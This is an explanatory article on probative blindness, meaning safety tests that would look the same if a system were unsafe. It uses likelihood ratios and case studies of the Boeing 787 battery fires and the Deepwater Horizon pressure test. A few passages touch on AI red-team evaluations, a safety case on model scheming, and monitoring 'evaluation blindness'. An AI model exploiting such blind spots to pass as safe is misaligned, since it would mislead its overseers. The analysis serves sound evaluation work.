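# Probative blindness: safety evidence that would look the same if the system were unsafe

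## What it means for safety evidence to discriminate

Probative blindness is a safety engineering term for a test, review, audit or report that makes people more confident in a system but could not have shown them that the system was dangerous. One can check for it by asking whether the evidence would have looked different had the system been unsafe. If a dangerous system would have produced much the same result, the result is little or no reason to call this one safe, however much work went into it.

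Suppose a smoke alarm's test button sounds the horn but bypasses the smoke sensor. A householder who presses the button every month and hears the horn learns that the battery and horn work, but learns nothing about the sensor, because an alarm with a dead sensor would make the same noise. The test therefore can't justify confidence that the alarm would go off in a fire.

### The definition

The term "probative blindness" dates from 2014, when John McDermid, a professor of software engineering at the University of York, gave a keynote titled *Probative blindness* at a system safety conference in Manchester. He also wrote a conference paper of the same title with three colleagues, including Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) then developed the idea from four cases: battery fires on the Boeing 787, the Deepwater Horizon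 blowout, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and deaths in an Australian home insulation programme.

They define a probatively blind activity as one that gives stakeholders "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". They break this into three requirements:

- a specific safety activity took place at a particular time;
- someone intended or believed that it would provide new information about safety;
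- the organisation's belief about safety did not change as a result.

The word "specific" matters because probative blindness is a property of one piece of work by particular people. A fault tree analysis, which traces how component failures could combine into an accident, may be informative when one team does it and uninformative when another does. In Rae and Alexander's definition, the belief that counts is that of the people who decide whether to fly or drill, who are often not the people who did the analysis. If an engineer comes away from a calculation worried but the manager who reads the summary is reassured, the manager's belief is the one that counts.

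The definition relies on a distinction between three purposes a safety activity can serve, sometimes several at once. Rae and Alexander use "ensurance" for work that directly makes a system safer, such as adding a second, different means of shutting it down. "Assessment" is finding out how safe the system is, and "assurance" is demonstrating to other people that it is safe. Failing to uncover a hazard is not a flaw in a safety poster, because it isn't meant for assessment. Problems arise because people in the field often treat assessment and assurance as the same thing. Regulators typically assume that an activity which demonstrates safety would also have revealed any danger. When that assumption is wrong, the demonstration still goes ahead and produces false assurance, which is unjustified confidence that the system has met its safety goals.

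### The arithmetic

The question "would this have looked different?" has a numerical form. The likelihood ratio of a result is the probability of getting it if the system is safe, divided by the probability of getting it if the system is unsafe. Belief enters as odds, so that an 80% chance that a system is safe is odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the update:

posterior odds of safety = prior odds of safety × likelihood ratio

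Suppose an evaluator initially puts the odds that a system is safe at 4 to 1 and has a choice of two tests. Safe systems pass either test 95% of the time. Unsafe systems pass the lenient test 90% of the time and the strict test 10% of the time.

| | Lenient test | Strict test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe systems that pass | 95% | 95% |
| Unsafe systems that pass | 90% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.06 | 9.5 |
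| Belief in safety after a pass (from 80%) | 81% | 97% |
| Belief in safety after a fail (from 80%) | 67% | 18% |

A pass on the lenient test multiplies the odds that the system is good by 0.95/0.90, raising them from 4 to 1 to about 4.2 to 1, or from 80% to about 81%. A pass on the strict test multiplies them by 9.5, raising them to 38 to 1, or about 97%. The two results look alike on paper because in both cases the system passed a test that nearly all good systems pass. The tests differ only in how often bad systems pass, and certificates rarely include that number.

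In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such systems, 800 are safe. The lenient test passes 940 systems, of which 180 are unsafe. The strict test passes 780, of which 20 are unsafe. Anyone who judged the tests by their pass rates would prefer the lenient one.

Almost all of the 81% was there before the lenient test took place. A listener who hears "we are confident, and it passed" can easily miss this and credit the test with the confidence.

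It would take about 42 passes on the lenient test to provide as much evidence as one pass on the strict test, and only around 12% of safe systems would pass 42 times in a row. Both figures assume that the passes are independent. The smoke alarm's button bypasses the sensor every time, so a hundred presses provide no more evidence about the sensor than one.

The same rule applies in medicine. *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, an overview for clinicians, gives it for a patient's odds of having a disease, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* labels a likelihood ratio of 1 as having no diagnostic value. The idea has been slower to reach safety engineering. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed building it into assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is fit for use (a safety case is an assurance case about safety). They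 argue that evidence has to discriminate between a claim and its negation, not merely be consistent with the claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, which testers use to judge whether software has given the right output. Suppose an oracle was extensively validated against the previous version of the software, and the requirements have changed a little since. The validation seems fairly strong evidence that the oracle is sound, but an oracle that is wrong about the changed requirements would have done just as well in it. They therefore score the evidence at zero for those requirements.

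In practice, people seldom know the two probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend putting numbers on them in most cases, and think that judging each one low, medium or high provides much of the benefit. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly assesses whether the evidence is more expected if a claim is true than if it is false, without giving point estimates. Rough judgments are often enough to find the worst cases, such as relying on a sensor that sounds the same whether or not it works.

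### Instrument, decision rule and report

The likelihood ratio depends on the whole process that produces the verdict a decision maker receives, not just on the gauge or set of questions used. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. The harm rate they observe depends on the model, how they tried to provoke it, the scoring rule and the sampling, so changing the scoring rule changes the rate even when the model stays the same. Kaur also shows why a high success rate for the attackers is not enough to make a test informative. If a procedure draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, a run that draws none is no evidence about which kind of model was tested.

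So the pass rates in the table have to be rates for the whole procedure, which can lose the difference between safe and unsafe systems at three stages. The first is the instrument, which is whatever responds to the system, such as a sensor, a benchmark or an inspector's eyes. The second is the decision rule, written or unwritten, which turns the raw reading into "pass" or "fail". The third is the report, which carries the verdict to whoever acts on it.

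The smoke alarm's button is a blind instrument, but a decision rule can also be blind. Suppose the crew running the strict test treats any failure as a fault in the test and tries again, up to three attempts in total. If the attempts are independent, an unsafe system's chance of eventually passing rises from 10% to 27%. Nearly all safe systems pass, and the likelihood ratio of "passed" drops from 9.5 to 3.7. With no limit on attempts, every system eventually passes and the ratio falls to 1, even though the gauge works as well as before. Rae and Alexander call this practice "double dipping" and found it on Deepwater Horizon.

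In the same example, how much a reader should trust the system depends on how much of the testing is reported. Suppose the system fails twice and passes on the third attempt, and the report reads only "passed". A reader who assumes there was one test raises their confidence that the system is safe from 80% to 97%. A reader who knows about the retry rule, but not how many attempts were needed, should raise it only to 94%. A reader who sees the full log (fail, fail, pass) should lower it to about 10%, because a safe system fails the strict test only one time in twenty and this one has failed it twice.

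Reports can also fail to show the difference even when nobody has left out a reading. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) describes two failure modes and effects analyses, which are tables that list how each component might fail and what would follow. Engineers may have thought one of them through and used an AI system only to draft the formatting. For the other, an AI system may have generated the failure modes, and the engineers accepted them without exploring further themselves. The two tables can be identical, so an assessor who receives only the table cannot tell how it was produced.

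It matters whether the fault lies in the instrument, the decision rule or the report. Kaur borrows the data processing inequality from information theory, under which relabelling, aggregating or reformatting a result afterwards cannot raise the maximum information it could provide about the system. The instrument therefore sets the limit, and the decision rule and the report can only preserve or lose information. If the rule or the report is at fault, the informative reading may still be recoverable from a log, but if the instrument is at fault, there is no such reading to recover.

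*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes a related distinction for AI systems. It defines evaluation blindness as a failing state whose measurements look like those of a system that is not failing. The blindness is "structural" if no function of the available signals could tell the two apart, so detecting the failure requires a different kind of measurement. The milder "incidental" blindness occurs when a known monitor would have caught the failure but nobody had deployed it.

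### A difficulty in the definition

Rae and Alexander's third requirement, that belief did not change, causes problems outside the study of accidents. Suppose a manager believes that a system is safe, the system is in fact safe, and it passes the strict test. An activity took place, everyone expected it to be informative, and the manager's belief did not change. Read literally, all three requirements hold, so the strict test would be blind. That can't be right, since the test would very probably have failed an unsafe system.

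The requirement also excludes cases it should include. A worthless inspection that makes a doubter confident does change a belief, so the requirement rules it out, even though few outcomes are worse. Rae and Alexander's own examples include such a case, in which a risk assessment in the insulation programme left officials less aware of a danger than they had been before.

They worded the requirement this way to avoid defining blindness by whether the resulting belief was correct, which usually nobody can judge until afterwards. The wording does little harm in their own sample, because every system they studied had a real fault and they counted only activities that the accident documents linked to a direct cause of the accident. When the danger is known to have been there, saying that belief did not change means nearly the same as saying that the danger went unrevealed.

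The paper also contains a different and more useful reading. In their introduction, Rae and Alexander say that regulators assume a demonstration of safety would have revealed danger if danger were present, and they call an activity for which this is false an instance of probative blindness. Later, explaining the third requirement, they write of an activity's "inability" to cause a change in belief, which is a claim about what it could have done. On this counterfactual reading, the strict test is not blind, whatever the manager believed afterwards, and the lenient test is nearly blind even when the system it passes is safe. This is also the reading that the likelihood ratio quantifies.

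The drawback is that counterfactuals are harder to establish than beliefs. An investigator can often recover what people believed from minutes and sign-offs, but those records don't show how the test would have responded to a dangerous system. Someone has to work that out from how the test operates, or run the test on a system with a known fault. Kaur calls such a system a positive control, and observes that AI laboratories routinely build them but almost never publish how often their procedures catch them.

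Accidents are a skewed sample for judging whether a safety procedure was blind. Of the thousand systems above, the strict test passes 20 unsafe ones. If some of those later fail, investigators will find a test that everyone trusted, that returned a pass, and that changed nobody's mind. From the file alone, it will look just like the lenient test. A single miss is therefore weak evidence that a procedure was blind. The evidence is much stronger when investigators can show why the procedure would have missed the fault nearly every time, for instance because a scanner's resolution was too coarse for the defect. Rae and Alexander want the work extended to ordinary operation, where researchers could count how often safety activities lead to significant design changes. That seems right as long as the count covers many systems, since a good review can leave a safe system unchanged, and one such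 case shows nothing either way.

### Missing tests, accepted risks and fraud

Many safety failures are not probative blindness, and much of Rae and Alexander's method serves to exclude them. They listed the safety activities in each accident's documents and removed every one that fitted another description better.

The simplest case of missing safety evidence is a test that nobody performed. Investigators often write about what an inspection "would have" found, but an inspection that never happened didn't give anyone confidence, and anyone who looks for it can see that it is missing. A blind test, which would give the same result if the system were unsafe, hides that gap by producing a certificate.

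Probative blindness also doesn't include cases where people understood a risk and accepted it. In these cases the safety activity made somebody aware of the danger, but people were then unable or unwilling to act. Rae and Alexander call these cases "neither blind nor safe", and identify them by words or actions showing that awareness had increased. Such cases are not always easy to distinguish in practice. An entry reading "accepted risk" in a hazard log could mean that the signatories had weighed a serious danger and decided to accept it, or that the review had persuaded them there was no serious danger.

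They do not discuss fraud. They come closest when they set aside wilful negligence as a working assumption, arguing that actions alone cannot distinguish a reasonable person with a false belief from an unreasonable person with a true one. A forged certificate can be as uninformative to its recipient as a blind test. If the forger would have issued it whether or not the system was safe, its likelihood ratio is 1. But with fraud, somebody knows the certificate is forged and has a motive to hide it, and investigators can look for that person. With probative blindness, everyone involved may be sincere, including the people who did the test, in which case questioning them harder will reveal only their confidence.

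### Severe testing

Philosophy of science has a similar idea, the "severity requirement" in *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), which develops Karl Popper's view that a theory earns credit only by surviving serious attempts to refute it. Data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the hypothesis would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. A clean result from a blind test, one that an unsafe system would pass just as well, meets only the first condition.

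Deborah Mayo does not accept that a likelihood ratio captures how well evidence discriminates. One of her reasons is that the ratio depends only on the data observed. Given the log "fail, fail, pass", the ratio is the same whether the crew had planned exactly three attempts or had meant to keep going until something passed. Mayo wants to know how often the crew's method would pass a faulty system, and a crew that never stops until it gets a pass will always pass one. Much of this worry goes away if one assesses the final verdict of the whole procedure, including retries, though a committed error statistician would want the method's error rates reported even when the full log is available.

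The other reason is harder to answer. A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, which may not cover everything that could be true. Mayo takes an example from the work she is answering, in which someone sees one white swan and compares "90% of swans are white" with "all swans are black". The ratio is infinitely in favour of the first hypothesis, but one white swan does almost nothing to rule out the possibility that 30% or 60% of swans are white.

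"Unsafe" is a hypothesis of this loose kind, because it covers every way in which a system might be dangerous. In the smoke alarm example, suppose that pressing the button always sounds a working alarm, never sounds one with a dead battery, and always sounds one with a dead sensor. If nine in ten defective alarms have a dead battery and the rest have a dead sensor, only 10% of defective alarms pass, and hearing the horn has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the proportions are reversed, 90% pass and the ratio is about 1.1. The same test gives different ratios because the mix of faults differs. Any estimate of how often unsafe systems pass a test therefore assumes a particular mix of faults, and we have no figures for faults that nobody has thought of yet.

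## The Boeing 787 battery: tests too weak to show the fault

In January 2013, batteries on two nearly new Boeing 787s failed nine days apart, in a way that Boeing's safety assessment had not allowed for. On January 7, a Japan Airlines 787 was parked at a gate in Boston, after its passengers and crew had left, when cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin. A mechanic opened the rear electronics bay and found heavy smoke coming from the lid of a battery and two small flames at its connector. On January 16, an All Nippon Airways 787 was climbing out of Yamaguchi in Japan when its pilots got a battery failure message and smelled something unusual. They landed at Takamatsu and evacuated the aircraft by slide, and four people had minor injuries. Regulators around the world then grounded the fleet.

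Both aircraft used the same model of lithium-ion battery, which has eight cells in an aluminium case. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on Boston, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), concludes that a short circuit inside one cell caused thermal runaway, an uncontrollable rise in temperature and pressure, which then spread to other cells. The Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) describes much the same sequence at Takamatsu, where six of the eight cells vented, bursting open under pressure and releasing hot gas and electrolyte. Neither board could establish what had caused the short circuits.

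Boeing had hired the French company Thales to design the power system that included the batteries, and Thales had hired the Japanese manufacturer GS Yuasa to make them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft.

### The nail test

In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to short-circuit it and see how the surrounding cells would respond. The pierced cell heated up and vented smoke, while its neighbours got warmer but did not vent. Boeing used this result and the service record of some industrial cells to conclude that a short circuit would affect only one cell and that the aircraft's ventilation could handle the smoke.

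The test battery was a preproduction unit whose vents were arranged differently from those in the final design. GS Yuasa tested it at the temperature of the electronics bay in a typical flight, about 10–15°C, although the battery's maximum operating temperature was 70°C. The case was also not grounded, whereas on a 787 a wire connects it to the aircraft's electrical ground. The companies said they had done other nail tests on whole batteries, but the NTSB had no documentation of those tests to review.

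The ground wire matters because it gives current a path through the case. A cell in runaway swells and melts the plastic around it. If the cell then touches the steel bar that braces the grounded case, a large current can flow through the case and cause arcing, which adds heat.

After the 2013 failures, both boards had nail tests done on the type of battery that had failed.

| Test | Battery temperature | Case grounded | Cells that vented |
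| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | about 10–15°C | No | Pierced cell only |
| JTSB | 30°C | No | Pierced cell only |
| NTSB | 11–14°C | Yes | Pierced cell only |
| JTSB | 30°C | Yes | All eight |
| JTSB | 70°C | Yes | Four, before the testers stopped |
| NTSB | 70°C | No | All eight |

The second row is the most useful for judging the 2006 test because its battery served as a known-unsafe control, a system already known to have the fault. Batteries of this type had already failed on two aircraft, yet this one gave the same clean result in a set-up much like GS Yuasa's. GS Yuasa's result was therefore little reason to think that runaway would not spread.

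The JTSB thinks it very likely that the failure did not spread in the 2006 test because the case was not grounded. Its own two tests at 30°C support this, although the grounded battery was also connected to its charger and the ungrounded one was not. But in the NTSB's tests, the failure also stayed in one cell of the cool, grounded battery, perhaps because the ground wire melted within 30 seconds and cut off the current. That set-up also lacked some of the ground paths on a real 787. At 70°C, the failure spread in both batteries, with or without grounding. So if GS Yuasa had added a ground wire in 2006 and changed nothing else, the battery might still have passed.

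Each row is also a single run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Suppose thermal runaway spreads in half of all realistic tests of a dangerous battery and never in tests of a safe one. One test without spread then gives a likelihood ratio of only 2 in favour of safety, while five such tests on five batteries give a ratio of 32. The NTSB criticised GS Yuasa's test for its conditions and its lack of repeated trials.

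A Boeing representative cited other clean results at the NTSB's hearing in April 2013. In the abuse tests for certification, testers had short-circuited the battery's terminals, overcharged it and run it down to zero volts, all at 70°C. No cell went into runaway in any of these tests, so the results would have been the same whether or not runaway could spread from one cell to another.

### Scanning the cells

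GS Yuasa X-rayed every finished cell in a CT scanner. An inspector checked the images for bad welds and stray debris, since a metal particle can pierce the thin separator between the electrodes and cause a short circuit. The company said it rejected fewer than 1% of cells. When NTSB investigators visited the factory after the Boston fire, they found the scans too coarse to show many features inside the cells, including the individual layers of the windings (the rolled-up foil electrodes). Small debris might not have been visible either, and GS Yuasa said it had not been aware of this.

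One would expect a rejection rate below 1% whether nearly all the cells were free of debris or many contained debris too small for the scanner to detect. GS Yuasa could have distinguished the two cases by sealing metal particles of known sizes into a few cells and checking whether inspectors found them.

The windings also had wrinkles. Rae and Alexander write that GS Yuasa intended its inspections to detect both wrinkles and debris. According to the NTSB, however, inspectors used the scans to look for weld defects and debris, and the company had no process for finding wrinkles that formed as workers wound and flattened the electrodes, so it lacked an inspection for wrinkles rather than having one that couldn't detect them. The NTSB's own scans showed wrinkled or separated windings in all 40 cells it examined, from five batteries. A laboratory that took apart one of those cells counted more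 than 90 creases running the full width of the electrodes.

It's less clear that sharper scans would have prevented the two failures. In comments that the NTSB printed with its report, France's air accident investigation bureau objected that nobody had proved that wrinkles cause the lithium deposits that can short-circuit a cell. It added that investigators had found no debris in the Boston battery or in the other batteries they examined. According to the JTSB, however, a firm working for Boeing found a copper particle that had pierced some layers of separator in another cell. And if nearly every cell has wrinkles, wrinkles alone can't explain why only a few batteries failed.

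### The predicted failure rate

Boeing's safety assessment of the electrical system, dated September 2009, estimated the rate of cell venting at about one in 10 million flight hours. (Rae and Alexander give one in 10 billion, but both investigation boards give 10 million.) The figure came from about 14,000 industrial lithium-ion cells of a similar design made by GS Yuasa, none of which had failed.

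A long enough record with no failures can support a very low failure rate. A 787 carries two batteries of the model that failed, a main battery and one that starts the auxiliary power unit in its tail, with 16 cells between them. If all 14,000 industrial cells had run continuously for about four years without failing, that would rule out a rate above one failure per aircraft in 10 million hours, at the usual 95% confidence level. But it would do so only for cells used in the same way, because a design that worked reliably on the ground could still be unreliable in the air. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing the industrial cells' workload and surroundings with those on an aircraft, where changes in altitude, for example, put extra stress on the cells.

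By the day of the Takamatsu failure, the 787s in service had flown 51,662 hours. The prediction implies:

expected venting events = 51,662 ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 0.005

There had been two events. If the prediction were right and the failures independent, the chance of two or more by then would be about 1 in 75,000. The observed rate was one per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but they are enough to reject this prediction. In its recommendations to the FAA, the JTSB (2014) counted a third event, in January 2014, when the fleet had flown less than 250,000 hours. With three events, the observed rate was still at least 120 times the predicted rate.

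Test flights were unlikely to expose the error. The 787 flew about 6,000 hours of tests. If an aircraft's batteries vent on average once every 26,000 flight hours, the chance of no venting in 6,000 hours is 79%.

The assessment also underestimated how bad a failure could be. It treated overcharging as the only known way for a battery to catch fire, so Boeing required protections that would limit overcharging to once in a billion flight hours. It listed an internal short circuit only as a cause of venting without fire. This relied on an assumption, taken from the nail test but not explicitly stated, that the failure would stay in one cell. Because Boeing's calculations assumed that runaway couldn't spread, they would have come out the same even if it could.

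There had been warnings by then. In November 2006, a development battery caught fire at the company making the charger, and investigators suspected that one cell had short-circuited internally and at least one other had then been overcharged. In July 2009, a cell vented in a laboratory during a test of the whole electrical system. GS Yuasa and Thales redesigned the battery after each event, mainly to prevent improper charging. The failures changed what engineers believed about charging, but Boeing's assessment still assumed that an internal short circuit would affect only one cell.

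### Four approvals of one result

GS Yuasa, Thales, Boeing and the FAA all accepted that assessment or the analysis behind it, but each organisation relied on the work of the one before. GS Yuasa ran the nail test and wrote a failure analysis with help from Thales and Boeing. Boeing based its own failure analysis on GS Yuasa's, and the FAA used Boeing's documents to find that the battery met its requirements. Some of the reviewers were Boeing engineers whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf.

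In the hypothetical test from earlier, a dangerous battery passes half the time and a safe one always passes. Someone who starts 80% confident that the battery is safe should be 89% confident after one clean test, and 98% confident after four clean tests on different batteries. If four organisations endorse one clean test, and the last three would have accepted it whatever the battery was like, confidence should stay at 89%. The 2006 test deserved even less weight than a clean result in the hypothetical test, because it left out conditions that make runaway spread.

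A review can add evidence of its own if the reviewer might notice a flaw, such as the missing ground wire. Here the reviewers had little chance of that, because the assessment neither stated nor justified the assumption. The FAA had set a special condition requiring the design to prevent self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure. But the NTSB found nothing in the agreed certification documents linking this condition to the assumption about short circuits or to a test of it. Nor did the assumption appear in the minutes it reviewed of monthly meetings between Boeing and the FAA. Certification engineers could therefore establish compliance by completing every item in the agreed plan, without asking what would happen if runaway spread.

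Oversight of the factory depended on a similar chain. Thales audited GS Yuasa in 2011 and 2012 and found 11 discrepancies, none directly related to how the company made cells or batteries. Boeing relied on Thales and did no audits before the batteries failed. The FAA did none because it regarded the battery as part of a redundant system rather than a critical component. After the Boston fire, Boeing audited its suppliers and found 17 violations of its requirements. Most of those at GS Yuasa concerned written procedures and getting approval for changes, so an earlier audit of the same kind might well have missed the coarse scans too.

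### A better test, and the return to service

In May 2014, the NTSB recommended a test that could have revealed the danger. Testers would force one cell into runaway in a battery installed as it is on the aircraft, under the conditions that produce the most severe outcome. The manufacturer would then have to show that the installation prevents hazardous effects if the failure spreads or if fire, electrolyte or debris escapes. The failure spread in both of the 70°C tests in the table above, so heating the battery to that temperature might have been enough to expose the fault in 2006.

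By then the 787 had been flying again for a year. Boeing and its contractors had run more than 40 kinds of test to understand the failures, and others to support a redesign. Boeing added insulation between the cells, vents in the battery case and a charger with a narrower voltage range. It also put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure, with a duct to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft.

Boeing tested the enclosure and duct with two batteries of the old type, in which it knew a failure could spread between cells. In one test, according to the JTSB, Boeing heated a cell until it vented, and a second cell then vented too. This was a better test of the enclosure than using batteries in which a failure might not spread. The earlier safety argument had relied on a short circuit staying in one cell, whereas the new one relied on the enclosure to protect the aircraft even if every cell failed.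 That change made sense because nobody knew what had caused the short circuits or could promise that they would stop.

The FAA approved the changes in April 2013, and the grounding ended when Ethiopian Airlines resumed flights on April 27, according to AINonline (2014). In January 2014, a redesigned battery vented on a 787 parked at Narita airport, near Tokyo. According to preliminary information from the NTSB, only one cell vented and the enclosure contained the electrolyte. The incident is only weak evidence that the new insulation stops a failure from spreading, because the old battery had also kept the failure to one cell in two of the boards' five nail tests. It is better evidence for the enclosure, which contained a real failure in service.

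## Deepwater Horizon: failed pressure tests read as passes

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon tested whether an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico was sealed. The pressure readings showed that it was leaking, but the people running the test decided that the well had passed. Later that evening, oil and gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people. Unlike the nail test on the 787's battery, which was too weak to expose the fault, this test did expose it, but the crew had no sound rule for judging from the readings whether the well had passed.

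BP operated the Macondo well, Transocean owned the rig and employed the drilling crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the bottom of the well. *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), a report by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), explains that the crew was preparing to leave the well so that another rig could later start production. Heavy drilling mud had helped hold back the oil and gas. The crew was about to replace much of it with lighter seawater, and the cement would then have to hold back the oil and gas.

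### How a negative pressure test works

A negative pressure test tries out those conditions in advance. The crew replaces some of the mud with seawater and closes a rubber seal, called the annular preventer, around the drill pipe at the seabed. The seal keeps the mud in the riser, the wide pipe between the seabed and the rig, from pressing on the well below. The crew then opens the top of the drill pipe and "bleeds" it, letting fluid out until the pressure falls to zero, before closing it and watching the gauge. If the cement leaks, oil and gas enter the well and the pressure rises. Otherwise, it stays at zero.

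The well had already passed two other kinds of pressure test that day, but neither could have revealed bad cement at the bottom. In one, the crew held the well at 2,700 pounds per square inch (psi) for half an hour, but a plug above the cement kept that pressure from reaching it. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), written for the US National Commission that investigated the spill, says only the negative test could check the cement. Yet the earlier pass was one reason the crew trusted the well, according to the CSB's volume on human factors (2016).

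### The readings

When the crew closed the annular preventer, shortly before 5 pm, the drill pipe pressure was 2,325 psi, about 700 psi higher than it should have been. Nobody on the rig seems to have worked out the expected figure. The excess was a sign that some of the spacer, a thick fluid pumped between the mud and the seawater, was still below the seal, when all of it should have been above. The crew then started bleeding pressure from the pipe.

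| Time | What the crew did | Drill pipe after bleeding | Drill pipe after closing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4:58 pm | Bled the drill pipe | 260 psi | 1,262 psi |
| 5:26 pm | Tightened the seal and bled the pipe again | 0 psi | 773 psi and rising |
| 5:53 pm | Bled the well through the kill line | About 0 psi | 1,400 psi |
| From 6:40 pm | Bled the kill line and watched it for 30 minutes | Not bled | Still 1,400 psi |

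After the 4:58 attempt, the crew saw the fluid level in the riser falling, which meant the annular preventer was leaking. They tightened it and topped up the riser, and the level held. The leak could have explained the 4:58 readings, but not what happened at 5:26, after the repair. About 15 barrels of fluid came out, when a sealed well would have released three to five, and the pressure climbed again. The 1,400 psi that followed was roughly what the reservoir would have produced with no cement at the bottom of the well.

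### The "bladder effect"

According to BP witnesses, Transocean's night toolpusher, who supervised the drilling crew, attributed the 1,400 psi to a "bladder effect". On this theory, heavy fluid in the riser pressed on the rubber seal, which squeezed the fluid below and raised the pressure in the drill pipe. He reportedly said this happened all the time. He died in the explosion, and Transocean has challenged the witnesses' accounts.

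Every industry expert the Chief Counsel's team consulted said no such effect exists. Even if it did, bleeding the well would have removed the pressure, and the crew had already bled it three times.

Rae and Alexander call this "post-hoc rationalisation", meaning that people shift the standard after seeing a result so that they can accept it. During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight, engineers similarly discounted a model that predicted dangerous damage. But an explanation isn't wrong just because someone thought of it afterwards. The crew also blamed a leak in the annular preventer only after seeing odd readings, and it was indeed leaking. They could see the fluid dropping and check that it stopped when they tightened the seal. Nobody checked the bladder effect in a comparable way.

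If the theory was right and pressure in sound wells often climbs to 1,400 psi after bleeding, then such a climb is little evidence of a leak. That would have made the drill pipe gauge not much use for judging the cement, which was a reason for the crew to find another test rather than to believe that the well was sealed.

### The switch to the kill line

They then ran another test on the kill line, a narrower pipe that runs from the rig to the valves on the seabed. BP's permit application had specified this line. The Chief Counsel's team thinks that the night well site leader, one of two BP supervisors who took turns overseeing the work, also wanted to switch to it because the drill pipe reading worried him. The crew bled the pressure on the kill line to zero, and less than a barrel came out. For 30 minutes they saw no flow and no rise in pressure.

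Both pipes were open to the same space, so they should have shown the same pressure. Instead, one read zero and the other 1,400 psi. The spacer may have clogged the kill line. BP had made it from leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock, because pumping the material through the well first let the company dump it at sea instead of paying to dispose of it as hazardous waste. The Chief Counsel's team found no evidence that anyone had ever used or tested such a spacer. The CSB adds that the rig's pumps were less efficient than the crew assumed, so the crew pumped too little seawater to push all of the spacer clear. A closed valve or frozen gas could also have blocked the line, and nobody knows which of the three it was.

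A blocked kill line reads zero whether or not the well leaks, so its reading has a likelihood ratio of 1. The drill pipe gauge was still informative. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) concludes that trying to bleed the drill pipe again at the end would probably have revealed that the pipe was connected to the reservoir.

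### A verdict without criteria

At about 8 pm the group accepted the test and moved on to removing the rest of the mud. The final written procedure contained little more than an instruction to conduct the test. It gave no expected pressures, criteria for passing or plan for a failure. "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails," the day well site leader told BP's investigators. Both well site leaders described the standard for passing as whether fluid flowed. This unwritten standard ignored pressure, and the kill line met it.

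Shortly before 9 pm, the night leader told a BP engineer in Houston that the test had run into problems but that they were resolved. The engineer had the rig's data on his screen, and the Chief Counsel's team found no sign that anyone onshore pursued the matter further.

The CSB attributes the decision partly to confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The night leader recalled taking part in about 50 earlier negative pressure tests, none of which had failed as far as he knew. If one well in 50 leaked and the test caught every leak, there would still be a 36% chance of seeing no failures in 50 tests, so his experience gave only limited support for believing that this well was sealed.

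Tabibzadeh, von Winterfeldt and Meshkati (2018), in *A Signal Detection Model to Interpret Safety Tests in Offshore Oil Drilling*, calculated the pressure above which a crew should reject a well like Macondo. They assumed a 2% chance of a leaking well, a 1% chance of a leaking annular preventer, and that accepting a leaking well costs 2,000 times as much as rejecting a sound one. The cut-off was 247 psi. When they lowered the chance of a leaking well to one in 100,000 and the cost ratio to 300, it rose only to 837 psi. With the same chance of a leaking well and a cost ratio of 250, a crew following the model would accept the well at any pressure, so it would have no reason to run the test. The inputs are assumptions, so 247 psi is not an industry standard, but 1,400 psi is far above even the 837 psi cut-off.

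### The cement tests

Halliburton had been getting unfavourable results from its laboratory since February. The cement was a foam, lightened with nitrogen bubbles to a target density of 14.5 pounds per gallon. A sample of stable foam sets at that density from top to bottom, but if gas escapes or the bubbles move, the sample ends up too dense or uneven. Before some tests, technicians "conditioned" the slurry, preparing it for a set time to imitate its trip down the well.

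| Test began | Conditioning | Density at top | Density at bottom | Result reached BP before the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 13 | None | 16.8 | 17.6 | No |
| February 17 | 2 hours | 15.9 | 15.9 | Yes |
| April 13 | 1.5 hours | 15.7 | 15.1 | No |
| April 18 | 3 hours | 15.0 | 15.0 | No |

The first three results indicated unstable foam, and the fourth was borderline. Rae and Alexander write that people blamed the three bad results on the tests rather than the cement. After the blowout, Halliburton argued that the February tests used a different recipe and different assumptions about the well, and that technicians had done the April 13 test improperly. The *Chief Counsel's Report* says the February recipe did contain about twice as much retarder, an additive that slows setting and can make foam less stable. But Halliburton supplied no witness to support its claim about April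 13. Experts told the Chief Counsel's team that three hours of hot conditioning had biased the April 18 test towards success.

Chevron later ran nine tests for the commission with the same kinds of ingredients and could not produce a stable foam in any of them. Laboratory tests may not match conditions in a well, but 12 clear failures in 13 tests are hard to explain by poor technique.

Rae and Alexander say that the April 18 test finished only after the cement was in the well. Halliburton's earlier public statement that the test took 48 hours would support this, but the company later said its records showed the test finishing on the afternoon of April 19, more than three hours before the cement job began. The Chief Counsel's team could not confirm the later account and found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the result before pumping. BP received the result on April 26, six days after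 the blowout, so it could not have affected BP's decision to go ahead.

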